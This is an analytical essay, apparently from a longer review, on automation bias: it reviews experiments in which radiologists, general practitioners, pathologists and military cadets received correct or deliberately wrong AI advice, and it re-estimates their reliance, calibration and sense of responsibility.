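A reader's overall accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong suggestions, overall accuracy is (1 − *e*) times the reader's accuracy when the suggestion is right, plus *e* times their accuracy when it is wrong. In the experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so *e* was 30%. A useful system would be wrong much less often, perhaps 5% of the time.

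| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced | Very experienced | Copying every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% | 70% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% | 95% |

The inexperienced readers were supposedly relying on the system too much, but they also got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong when the right answer was on the screen. Given how often the system was wrong in the experiment, they would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers did only about one point better than they would have by copying.

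If 5% of the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers would make most of their mistakes when the suggestion was right. In 1,000 mammograms, they would make about 233 errors, about 40 with wrong suggestions and 193 with right ones. This assumes that they would treat each suggestion as they did in the experiment. If a system were almost always right, they would probably reject less of its good advice but also check it less, so they might catch even fewer of its errors.

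### What the missing baseline hides

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, a limitation they acknowledge. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored 75%, the benefit was about 5 points and the harm about 55. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

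The experiment didn't measure how the readers scored without suggestions, so nobody can tell whether they would have done better alone. At the experiment's error rate, the suggestions lowered the inexperienced readers' scores only if they could have scored more than 61.7% alone. A reader who could score 65% alone would benefit if fewer than about 25% of the suggestions were wrong. A reader who could score 75% alone would benefit only if fewer than about 8% were wrong.

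In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from a baseline of 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers' misses were errors of omission, and the cases were deliberately chosen to include an unusually large number of AI mistakes.

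Real mammography systems make fewer errors than the fictitious one, and the best evidence on their use is much more favourable. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut the image-reading workload by 44%. Dratsch's experiment is a warning about what may happen when such a system is wrong.

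### Middle-ear infections

Several later experiments compared the same clinicians with and without advice. The largest tested whether doctors and students could recognise middle-ear problems in children. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish general practitioners, trainee general practitioners and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to decide whether the eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for the diagnoses that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

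Readers' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% after they saw the advice. It rose from 67% to 83% when the advice was right, but fell from 41% to 25% when it was wrong. The three images with wrong advice were evidently harder to begin with, which made the errors in the advice harder to catch.

Participants answered before seeing the advice, so we can use the earlier model to estimate *q* (accepting wrong advice after answering correctly) and *p* (accepting right advice after answering incorrectly). The estimates below come from ratios that Hedman and colleagues report for each group.

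| Clinical experience | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after it | *q* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.47 | 0.60 |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors gave up nearly half their right answers, although Hedman and colleagues write that they "were not misled" by the incorrect suggestions. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, because they had more right answers to lose. They were still better than the others at telling good advice from bad, accepting more of the good and less of the bad. Students were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

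These estimates are rough. Participants also switched from right to wrong in 9% of the cases where the advice had agreed with them, so some changes came from inconsistency. The paper's count of individual decisions implies a final accuracy of 70%, not the reported 75%, so the true values of *p* may be higher than those in the table.

All four groups were still more accurate with the advice than without it, because the advice was right for 18 of the 21 photographs. But none reached the 86% they would have scored by copying it.

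### Where inexperience mattered, and where it did not

The clearest difference between novices and experts comes from a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in arteries, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings (19 of 30) without AI, but in only 23.3% (7 of 30) when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. With only nine readers, one unusually trusting person could have had a large effect on a group's result.

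Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast, though on even less evidence. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide from real case notes whether a child should have an autism evaluation. Each person judged two cases with software and two without. The software used BioBERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind today's chatbots, to underline sentences describing relevant behaviour and suggest a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in 0 of 4 decisions and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. When the suggestion was right, trainees did slightly better, with 11 of 16 decisions correct compared with 9 of 16 for the trained clinicians.

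The interaction between training and the software's correctness was statistically significant, but it rests on only ten decisions with wrong advice, involving two children. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one of those children's notes saying he had autism. The software wrongly suggested that he did not, and both trainees who saw his case with the software accepted its suggestion. Of the four trainees who saw the same notes without the software, three got it right.

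Differences also appear among trainees. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 residents on written breast-imaging cases in which a language model's advice was sometimes wrong. The odds of giving the model's wrong answer were about a tenth as high for more advanced residents as for less advanced ones. But the researchers counted any answer that matched the wrong advice as automation bias, including mistakes that residents would have made anyway, which are presumably more common among the less advanced.

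Experience had a less certain effect on the reading of bone X-rays. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. They collected the responses in 2021 and used a real image-recognition model, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants gave their own answer, saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

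When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, students gained 13.0 percentage points and radiographers 14.7. Radiographers scored higher in every condition, but never significantly so. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for radiographers, but the experiment does not establish that inexperience made them worse at judging the advice. Each participant saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

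On balance, inexperienced people seem more likely to follow wrong advice, but years in a job don't reliably predict who will resist it. Hedman and colleagues point out that a clinician with long experience may not have assessed many eardrums. A general practitioner may seldom learn whether a diagnosis of fluid behind the eardrum was correct, and Kahneman and Klein would not expect sound intuition to develop without such feedback. A hospital could better identify who needs protection from bad advice by measuring how accurately people do the task unaided.

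### Physicians given faulty language-model advice

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis along with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether AI-trained physicians can resist such advice when they are free to ignore it. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions if they wanted to. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

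The physicians given faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they were qualified, trained in AI and free to ignore the model. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. The comparison group also had good advice rather than none. As in the mammography experiment, the physicians given faulty advice may therefore have done worse partly because they lacked useful suggestions, not only because the errors misled them.

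People may be almost as willing to follow bad advice from a colleague as from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A junior doctor who follows a wrong suggestion on a screen may therefore be acting on a general habit, usually a useful one, of deferring to anyone who seems to know more.

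### Ten seconds to decide

None of these experiments tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. The participants assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with estimates from a real AI model. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

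The researchers calculated how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (P = 0.017). For example, if a pathologist's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the final estimate would be about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

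Giving the AI more weight under pressure may have been sensible, because the experts' own judgment got worse under the countdown while the AI's estimates stayed the same. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 under the countdown. With AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2. Part of the improvement with AI could be due to practice, because everyone completed the unaided round first.

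Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires, and counted how often wrong advice moved an expert from the right side to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 decisions with AI, or about 7%, while good advice corrected a wrong answer in only 29. These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The final estimates in these cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases, this difference could be chance.

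The 7% can't be compared with the values of *q* above, which were around one half in the ear experiment. Rosbach and colleagues divided the harmful changes by all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The chance that an expert gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong must have been higher than 7%.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The reliance score fell by about 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, so someone with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five. That difference is three times the effect of the countdown. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the result is better evidence about differences between established experts than about beginners. A ten-second countdown is also mild pressure compared with a deteriorating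 patient.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The most obvious way to stop people from copying wrong advice is to make them commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a simple form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before they can accept advice. Other forms delay the advice or require users to enter a reason for agreeing with it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive forcing among the main approaches to reducing over-reliance.

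Deciding first doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. Hedman's participants, Rainey's students and Rosbach's pathologists had all given their own answers before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still changed many of those answers. These experiments don't show whether deciding first reduced over-reliance, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. The trauma doctors described earlier rarely gave up a right answer they had already chosen, but they also rejected most corrections. Committing to an answer may make people more stubborn without making them better at judging advice. The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* had a similar drawback.

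A novice with a good adviser loses considerable accuracy by being stubborn. In the earlier worked example, reducing *q* from 0.70 to 0.40 would raise her accuracy by 2.7 points, but a fall in *p* from 0.80 to 0.72 would cancel that gain. Forcing steps therefore make most sense when the adviser is often wrong, or when the purpose is partly to make trainees practise.

The extra time needed is roughly the time an unaided decision takes. In the ear experiment that was up to 30 seconds for each photograph, which a clinic could probably spare. A pathologist with ten seconds would have little time left to consider the advice, and a doctor at a bedside may need several minutes to examine the patient. A written reason might take another half a minute. A delay lasts as long as its designer chooses, but it is wasted if the user spends it waiting for the answer.

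### Explanations

Wrong advice misled Dratsch's readers even though it came with a heatmap, a kind of explanation meant to help people notice faulty reasoning. The AI system was fictitious, so this is weak evidence about real heatmaps, but Rainey and colleagues tested real ones. On examinations that showed an abnormality, seeing the heatmap significantly reduced participants' accuracy, even before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Students' accuracy on these examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7%. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and a student who sees the wrong part of a wrist highlighted may stop looking at the fracture.

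Sánchez argues that explanations produced after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and may make advice more persuasive without helping anyone judge it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify. This suggests that evidence people can check quickly should be more useful than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

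Warren and colleagues tested this idea with 208 online participants, who decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model released in 2024. Participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on, and they overwhelmingly rated these more useful than the AI's explanations. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less turned to the documents. This is a safety problem because the people most likely to follow a wrong answer were less inclined to check the evidence for it. In the autism experiment, the trainees followed the wrong suggestions even though the evidence was already underlined in the child's notes.

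Reading a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary speed. Checking evidence takes longer, and Warren and colleagues allowed up to five minutes per claim. Few people will spend that time voluntarily. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened at least one of the sources behind a language model's answer only 22–28% of the time. A heatmap takes only a few seconds to look at, but it made students do worse on abnormal X-rays.

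### Stated confidence

Showing the system's confidence in each answer is the remedy that takes users the least time, since they can read a percentage or a colour in a second or two. Dratsch suggested it after the mammography experiment, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In principle, it lets users see which advice deserves a closer look, which the other remedies do not.

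Showing the AI's confidence can work only if that confidence is reliable. Rainey's model was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses, for a patient whose X-rays showed an abnormality. A student who used that figure to decide how far to trust the AI would have been more misled than one who saw no figure. Models also tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where their stated confidence may be wrong too.

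Showing how certain the advice is can help only if users act on that information. Hedman's participants saw a probability for every diagnosis and still gave up about half their right answers when the advice was wrong. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed uncertain recommendations about as often as more certain ones. An experiment with officer cadets tested the effect of stated confidence in a task that allowed much less time to think.

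People may need to know how often a system is right overall before they can interpret its confidence in a particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from the Lahore University of Management Sciences that began in January 2026, was designed to test providing both kinds of information. The plan was to enrol 50 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, tell some of them the model's baseline accuracy, and colour-code each answer to show how confident they should be in it. This would add seconds to each decision, whereas the AI-literacy course in the earlier trial took 20 hours and still left physicians vulnerable to the model's errors.

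## Officer cadets: advice on identifying targets under time pressure

Unlike the Swedish dispatchers, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to a cue about how far to trust the advice, changing their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as well tested. They also followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians of similar age. The researchers concluded that cadets have better-calibrated trust in AI and that their education may be the reason. The difference between the groups is fairly clear, but the experiment gives little evidence that education explains it.

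Officer cadets are training to become officers and will soon make decisions they have only practised. Armies already use AI to speed up such decisions. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Belgian and Australian researchers have gone beyond identifying targets and asked cadets to decide whether to attack. Their experiments also bear on whether people who use these systems feel less responsible or gradually lose some of their moral judgement.

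### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, and the public had taken the same survey in 2022.

Participants first learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and saw whether each answer was right. Then they identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so the picture alone might not be enough to identify the aircraft.

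After most answers, participants saw an identification from an adviser and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. Neither the AI nor the analyst existed, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
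|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (later analysis) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

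The most useful comparison is between the adjusted rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen this from the picture, and they account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

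#### Two sets of switching rates

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and doesn't reconcile them. The higher figures, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, cover every round in which participants received advice. The lower ones, 6.5% and 11.6%, come from a later comparison of the different advisers, and the paper doesn't state what they are percentages of. They may be roughly half as large because they count only some of the changes, such as those in the easier rounds, but still divide by all the rounds with advice. The published numbers aren't detailed enough to confirm this. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the rate for either one.

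The effect of testing appears only among the cadets, who changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. They changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). The public changed 11.7% of their answers with a well-tested adviser and 11.4% with a less-tested one.

#### Did cadets reject as much good advice?

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to reject less correct advice than the public. They conclude from the rejection rates of 44.4% and 45.1% that both groups were equally averse to it. But these rates seem to include people whose initial answer was already correct. Their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, equal the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's answer. Someone who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received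 matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the AI was right in half of these rounds and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice. Cadets would then have received about 258 correct identifications, of which 199 confirmed their first answer. That leaves 59 mistakes that the AI could have corrected, and cadets would have rejected the correction in 30, or about half. For the public, the same calculation gives 304 rejections out of 382, or about 80%. The cadets' figure could easily be far off, because it would change a lot if slightly more or less than half of the advice was right. Still, the similar percentages in the paper don't establish that the groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice.

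### Calibrated trust or better eyesight

The cadets' response to the description of testing is the best evidence for calibrated trust. It was sensible, since testing usually makes a system more reliable, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other. The cadets paid attention to a claim about reliability, but it remains untested whether they would notice how reliable an adviser really was, as calibrated trust requires.

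The advice was also wrong too often for cadets to benefit from judging well when to follow it. An adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss between two answers. In the earlier model, someone who is right 77% of the time gains from such an adviser only if *p* is more than about 3.3 times *q*. For most cadets, the best policy was to ignore the advice, so a cadet who always ignored it would have looked as well calibrated as one who judged it carefully. The mammography experiment's suggestions were right for most images, so ignoring them would have reduced accuracy much more.

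Cadets were also better at the task before any advice appeared. The public scored 52% during practice, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit, so some participants may not have understood the task or tried very hard. A person who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer, unlike a cadet who has clearly seen an enemy tail.

Horowitz and Kahn's original survey of 9,000 people, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gives some idea of how much skill matters. After AI advice, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with just over 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong. At that rate, the 25-point gap in practice scores between cadets and the public would reduce switching by only about 2 points, but the actual difference was 9 points. The difference in following wrong advice also remained after Kahn and colleagues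 adjusted for practice scores.

Skill may matter more than this suggests, because a score out of five is a very crude measure of it. If everyone in the public group had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 25, so most of the variation in their scores was probably luck. Adjusting for such a score therefore removes only part of the effect of skill. A longer practice session would have measured skill much better.

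The surveys were also three years apart, which makes them harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from using tools that have appeared since 2022. Cadets were also more sceptical than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

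The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 45% volunteered to complete the survey for a small bonus towards their course mark. They were mostly men (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and more of them had studied science or engineering. West Point had also selected them before teaching them, and the survey didn't include new cadets or unsuccessful applicants, who might have answered the same way.

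The paper's analysis does not directly support AI education as the cause. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether someone was a cadet, knowing more about AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. They acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would be a better way to find out.

### The USS Vincennes

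Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting correct output from a machine can be as harmful as accepting wrong output. Their example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

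The crew's error was under-reliance, but "rejected" may suggest a more deliberate choice than people make in such circumstances. Sailors who already believe that an attack is coming may misread a display or overlook it without deciding to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues admit to a similar uncertainty in their experiment, where participants who kept an answer the AI had contradicted may have distrusted the AI or simply felt sure of themselves. The remedies differ, since evidence that a system is reliable might persuade someone who distrusts it but wouldn't help someone who hasn't taken in what it shows.

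One accident can't show how common such errors are, but a large Israeli experiment by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found signs of aversion among military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 participants used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information.

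Refusing a strike is not necessarily a mistake. The result shows that participants preferred human sources, but not that they turned down strikes they should have approved. The gap disappeared with extra detail, but that does not prove the detail improved their judgment. The West Point cadets had not preferred human sources, perhaps because their answers had no consequences and the pictures showed no people.

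Individual attitudes may also matter less than the rules people work under. Early reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. A junior officer who knows exactly how far to trust a system can do little if standing orders require everyone to accept advice that isn't reliable enough.

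### Drone operators with four seconds to decide

The West Point survey can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because everyone had a time limit and the harder rounds changed both what people could see and how long they had. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels varied the time directly in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 36 cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others. They worked both with and without AI advice, which appeared after they had reviewed the details but before they decided.

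Some scenarios had an obvious answer, either because there were enemies and no risk to civilians or infrastructure, or because an attack was clearly unjustified. Others were moral dilemmas, where an attack might kill civilians or destroy infrastructure but holding back might lead to the deaths of allied troops. After each decision, participants saw an outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

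Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, in 1.8% of those that clearly didn't, and in 60.3% of the dilemmas. The paper reports no significant effect of either AI or time pressure on these rates. However, the rates would also stay the same if the AI's advice prompted as many attacks as it prevented.

Two other Belgian papers examined how the content of the advice affected decisions. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by the same four researchers, gave cadets an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the dilemmas. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, some of the advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not increase this effect. The preprint's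 task closely resembles Salatino and colleagues', and the two studies may involve some of the same people, so they may not be independent evidence.

Some civilian studies have found that haste does make people worse at using advice. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment on managing unmanned vehicles in which people caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. The pathologists described earlier also relied slightly more on AI under a countdown. These results suggest that time pressure can increase over-reliance, but not in every task, possibly because obviously wrong advice takes little time to reject. Four seconds might matter more when the errors are subtler.

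The preprint's supplement allows a tentative comparison with experienced officers. *Split-Second Decisions* explains that five expert officers assessed 55 difficult scenarios, and the researchers kept the 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The experts chose to attack 20% of the time. If Salatino and colleagues used the same 15 scenarios, and if the 20% refers to those 15, their participants attacked three times as often as the experts. But the supplement is unclear about whether the 20% covers the 15 scenarios or all 55. If it covers all 55, the experts' rate for the 15 could have been much higher, and the difference might disappear.

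### Feeling responsible

Salatino and colleagues found that participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI support, with an average rating of 69.1, compared with 75.2 without it. Time pressure also lowered the average rating, from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and the effect was stronger in the dilemmas. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants with AI support still felt largely responsible for what they did.

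The researchers worry that a weaker sense of responsibility could make people less careful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and her Australian colleagues, whose experiment appears below, discuss a related idea, moral buffering: people may defer to a machine partly because doing so will spare them guilt if things go wrong. An officer who approves a strike on a system's recommendation can share the blame with the system and with whoever decided to buy it. In an especially hard case, that comfort could be a reason to follow the advice despite doubts about it.

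The Belgian ratings are consistent with moral buffering but don't establish it. Participants gave the ratings after deciding, so the ratings can't show whether a wish to avoid guilt influenced the decision. The experiments also didn't include a human adviser for comparison. Advice from a colleague might reduce people's sense of responsibility just as much, and it may be reasonable to feel a little less responsible for a decision that someone else helped to make.

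Some findings also suggest that people don't simply hand over responsibility. According to *Split-Second Decisions*, participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made errors. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, participants said they felt less responsible with both, but an indirect measure of how much in control they felt rose in morally difficult situations. How responsible people say they feel may therefore be a poor measure of how engaged they are.

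### Shoot or withhold fire

Vision AI draws a box around an object in a video and labels it, for example as a vehicle or a person, but does not recommend shooting. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army, tested whether such labels affected the choices of 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The researchers wrote the labels to imitate those of Athena AI, a commercial system, and made some deliberately wrong.

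In August and September 2024, each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. The cadets played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A stranger approached with a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and with a gun or a phone in the other. The correct decision was to shoot only the people with weapons. Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage. The labels made no difference to their decisions, so the researchers showed darker, blurred footage to another 27, who might need the labels more.

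The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With clear footage, cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. With blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%) or none (66.7%), apparently by chance. But the study was too small to rule out useful effects. There were about 216 clear clips and 108 blurred clips for each kind of label, so a true difference of 8 points in the first round or 12 in the second could easily have gone undetected.

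Cadets had several reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. They also had twenty seconds, which was enough time to look for themselves, and some found the clips too slow. Still, 45% said that wrong labels had made their decision worse when the footage was blurred, compared with 34% when it was clear. Cadets remained highly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

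#### Who hesitated to shoot?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before firing. They report that, with clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have withheld fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. But the graph behind these figures groups the clips by what cadets did, not by what they should have done. On that reading, decisions to withhold fire were nearly always right, while almost a third of decisions to shoot were wrong.

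The other results fit this second reading. Cadets were right in 77.6% of clear clips. Together with the 96.1% and 68.9%, that figure implies that they fired in about 68% of clips, although only about half showed a weapon. With blurred footage they fired in about 72%. The main cause was the camera, which had an unusual shape. In the study's model, cadets who were given a wrong label in clear footage made the correct decision 94% of the time when they saw a man in military clothing with a rifle. When the man held the camera instead, this fell to 32%, because most cadets shot him.

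Because the cadets fired too readily, a label that reliably identified the camera could have prevented many wrong decisions, if they had believed it. If they had been too hesitant instead, the main worry would be that labels might encourage them to fire.

### Losing moral judgement through disuse

In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of "moral deskilling". Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues apply her argument to soldiers in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Her argument starts from the view, dating back to Aristotle, that good moral judgement is a skill. A person has to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, reach an overall judgement and act on it, and gets better at this only through practice.

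If a machine regularly does part of this work, people get less practice and their skill declines, which makes them depend on the machine more. Officers still need the skill because no system will cover every case. They may face a dilemma on which the software offers no guidance or bad guidance, and they will keep facing moral problems after leaving the army. For cadets, as for junior doctors, never developing the skill ("never-skilling") is probably a greater risk than losing it.

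Dobos and colleagues reply that the argument depends on soldiers paying attention to the machine's labels. Soldiers who look at the scene, make up their own minds and give the labels no weight still get as much practice as they would without them. The same reply applies to optimists, who expect AI to reduce civilian deaths, because the labels can't prevent deaths if nobody uses them. Dobos and colleagues say researchers need to find out when soldiers ignore such tools, but they don't claim that soldiers always will.

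The reply is a fair correction to a debate that had little evidence, but it is weakest for the decisions that require the most moral skill. In the Australian clips, the right decision followed almost directly from what the person was holding, so a cadet who mistook a camera for a rifle had made an error of perception rather than an error in weighing one life against another. In the Belgian dilemmas, participants did have to weigh lives, and the AI's advice influenced their choices. People may well trust their own eyes over a label and still welcome help with a choice that has no clear answer.

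But officers who take advice don't necessarily lose practice. An officer who argues with a recommendation, or uses it to notice a risk to civilians, may get more practice in moral reasoning than one who decides alone. Vallor's article covers moral "upskilling" as well as deskilling. The argument for deskilling also depends on people having no other way to practise, but armies rehearse rare decisions far more often than they make them. An academy could have cadets work through dilemmas without AI and explain their choices before seeing what a system recommends.

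Each of these experiments recorded only a brief session with the advice, so none measured whether anyone's moral judgement got better or worse with use. Moral deskilling over years of use remains a plausible hypothesis, but it would be hard to test. A doctor's diagnosis can turn out to be wrong, whereas the Belgian team's own experts disagreed about when to attack, so researchers would first have to settle what counts as good judgement.

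## Language models advising military planners: one simulation and several exercises

Planning staffs now use language models for large pieces of work, including courses of action, the military term for possible plans for carrying out a mission. An error in a plan can be harder to catch than a wrong label on a video, because the plan can seem sound until somebody works out whether there is enough fuel for it. One small controlled experiment has tested this kind of advice on people with no military background. Most of the other evidence comes from armed forces describing their own exercises.

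### Defending a simulated site

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to protect a secure site from intruders, attacks and hazards, some of which were false alarms. The researchers worked for CAE, a simulation company, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. All the participants were CAE employees, and none reported military experience.

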